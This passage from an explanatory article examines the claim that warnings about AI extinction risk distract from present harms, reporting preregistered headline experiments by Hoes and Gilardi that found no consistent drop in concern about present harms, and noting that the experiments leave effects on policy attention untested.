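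They also argue that talk of superintelligence costs companies nothing in the near term, because profits will continue if AI stays under control and will no longer matter if it doesn't. This is a fair point about a company that funds research on distant risks while lobbying against rules for its current products. It applies less well to the Observatory, whose proposed treaty would cost the developers of the largest models money.

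### Experiments on distraction

The distraction argument has appeared mostly in the press. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that such criticism has had little rigorous academic treatment. Part of the argument can be tested. If warnings about extinction distract people, those who read them should become less concerned about present harms.

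Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

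The catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is a modest change. The study had a control group, so it is better evidence than the Observatory's own surveys that such coverage changes minds.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines became slightly more convinced that AI could cause such harms. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the fall, and its participants considered present harms more likely than existential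 ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of repeated coverage, since participants saw five headlines once. It also leaves much of Dobbe's argument untested, because he was talking about companies and governments. Readers can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but a parliamentary committee that discusses superintelligence for an afternoon cannot use that time to discuss discrimination by welfare algorithms. To test whether present harms are being neglected in this way, researchers would have to compare how much parliamentary time and research money went to them before and after extinction became a prominent subject.
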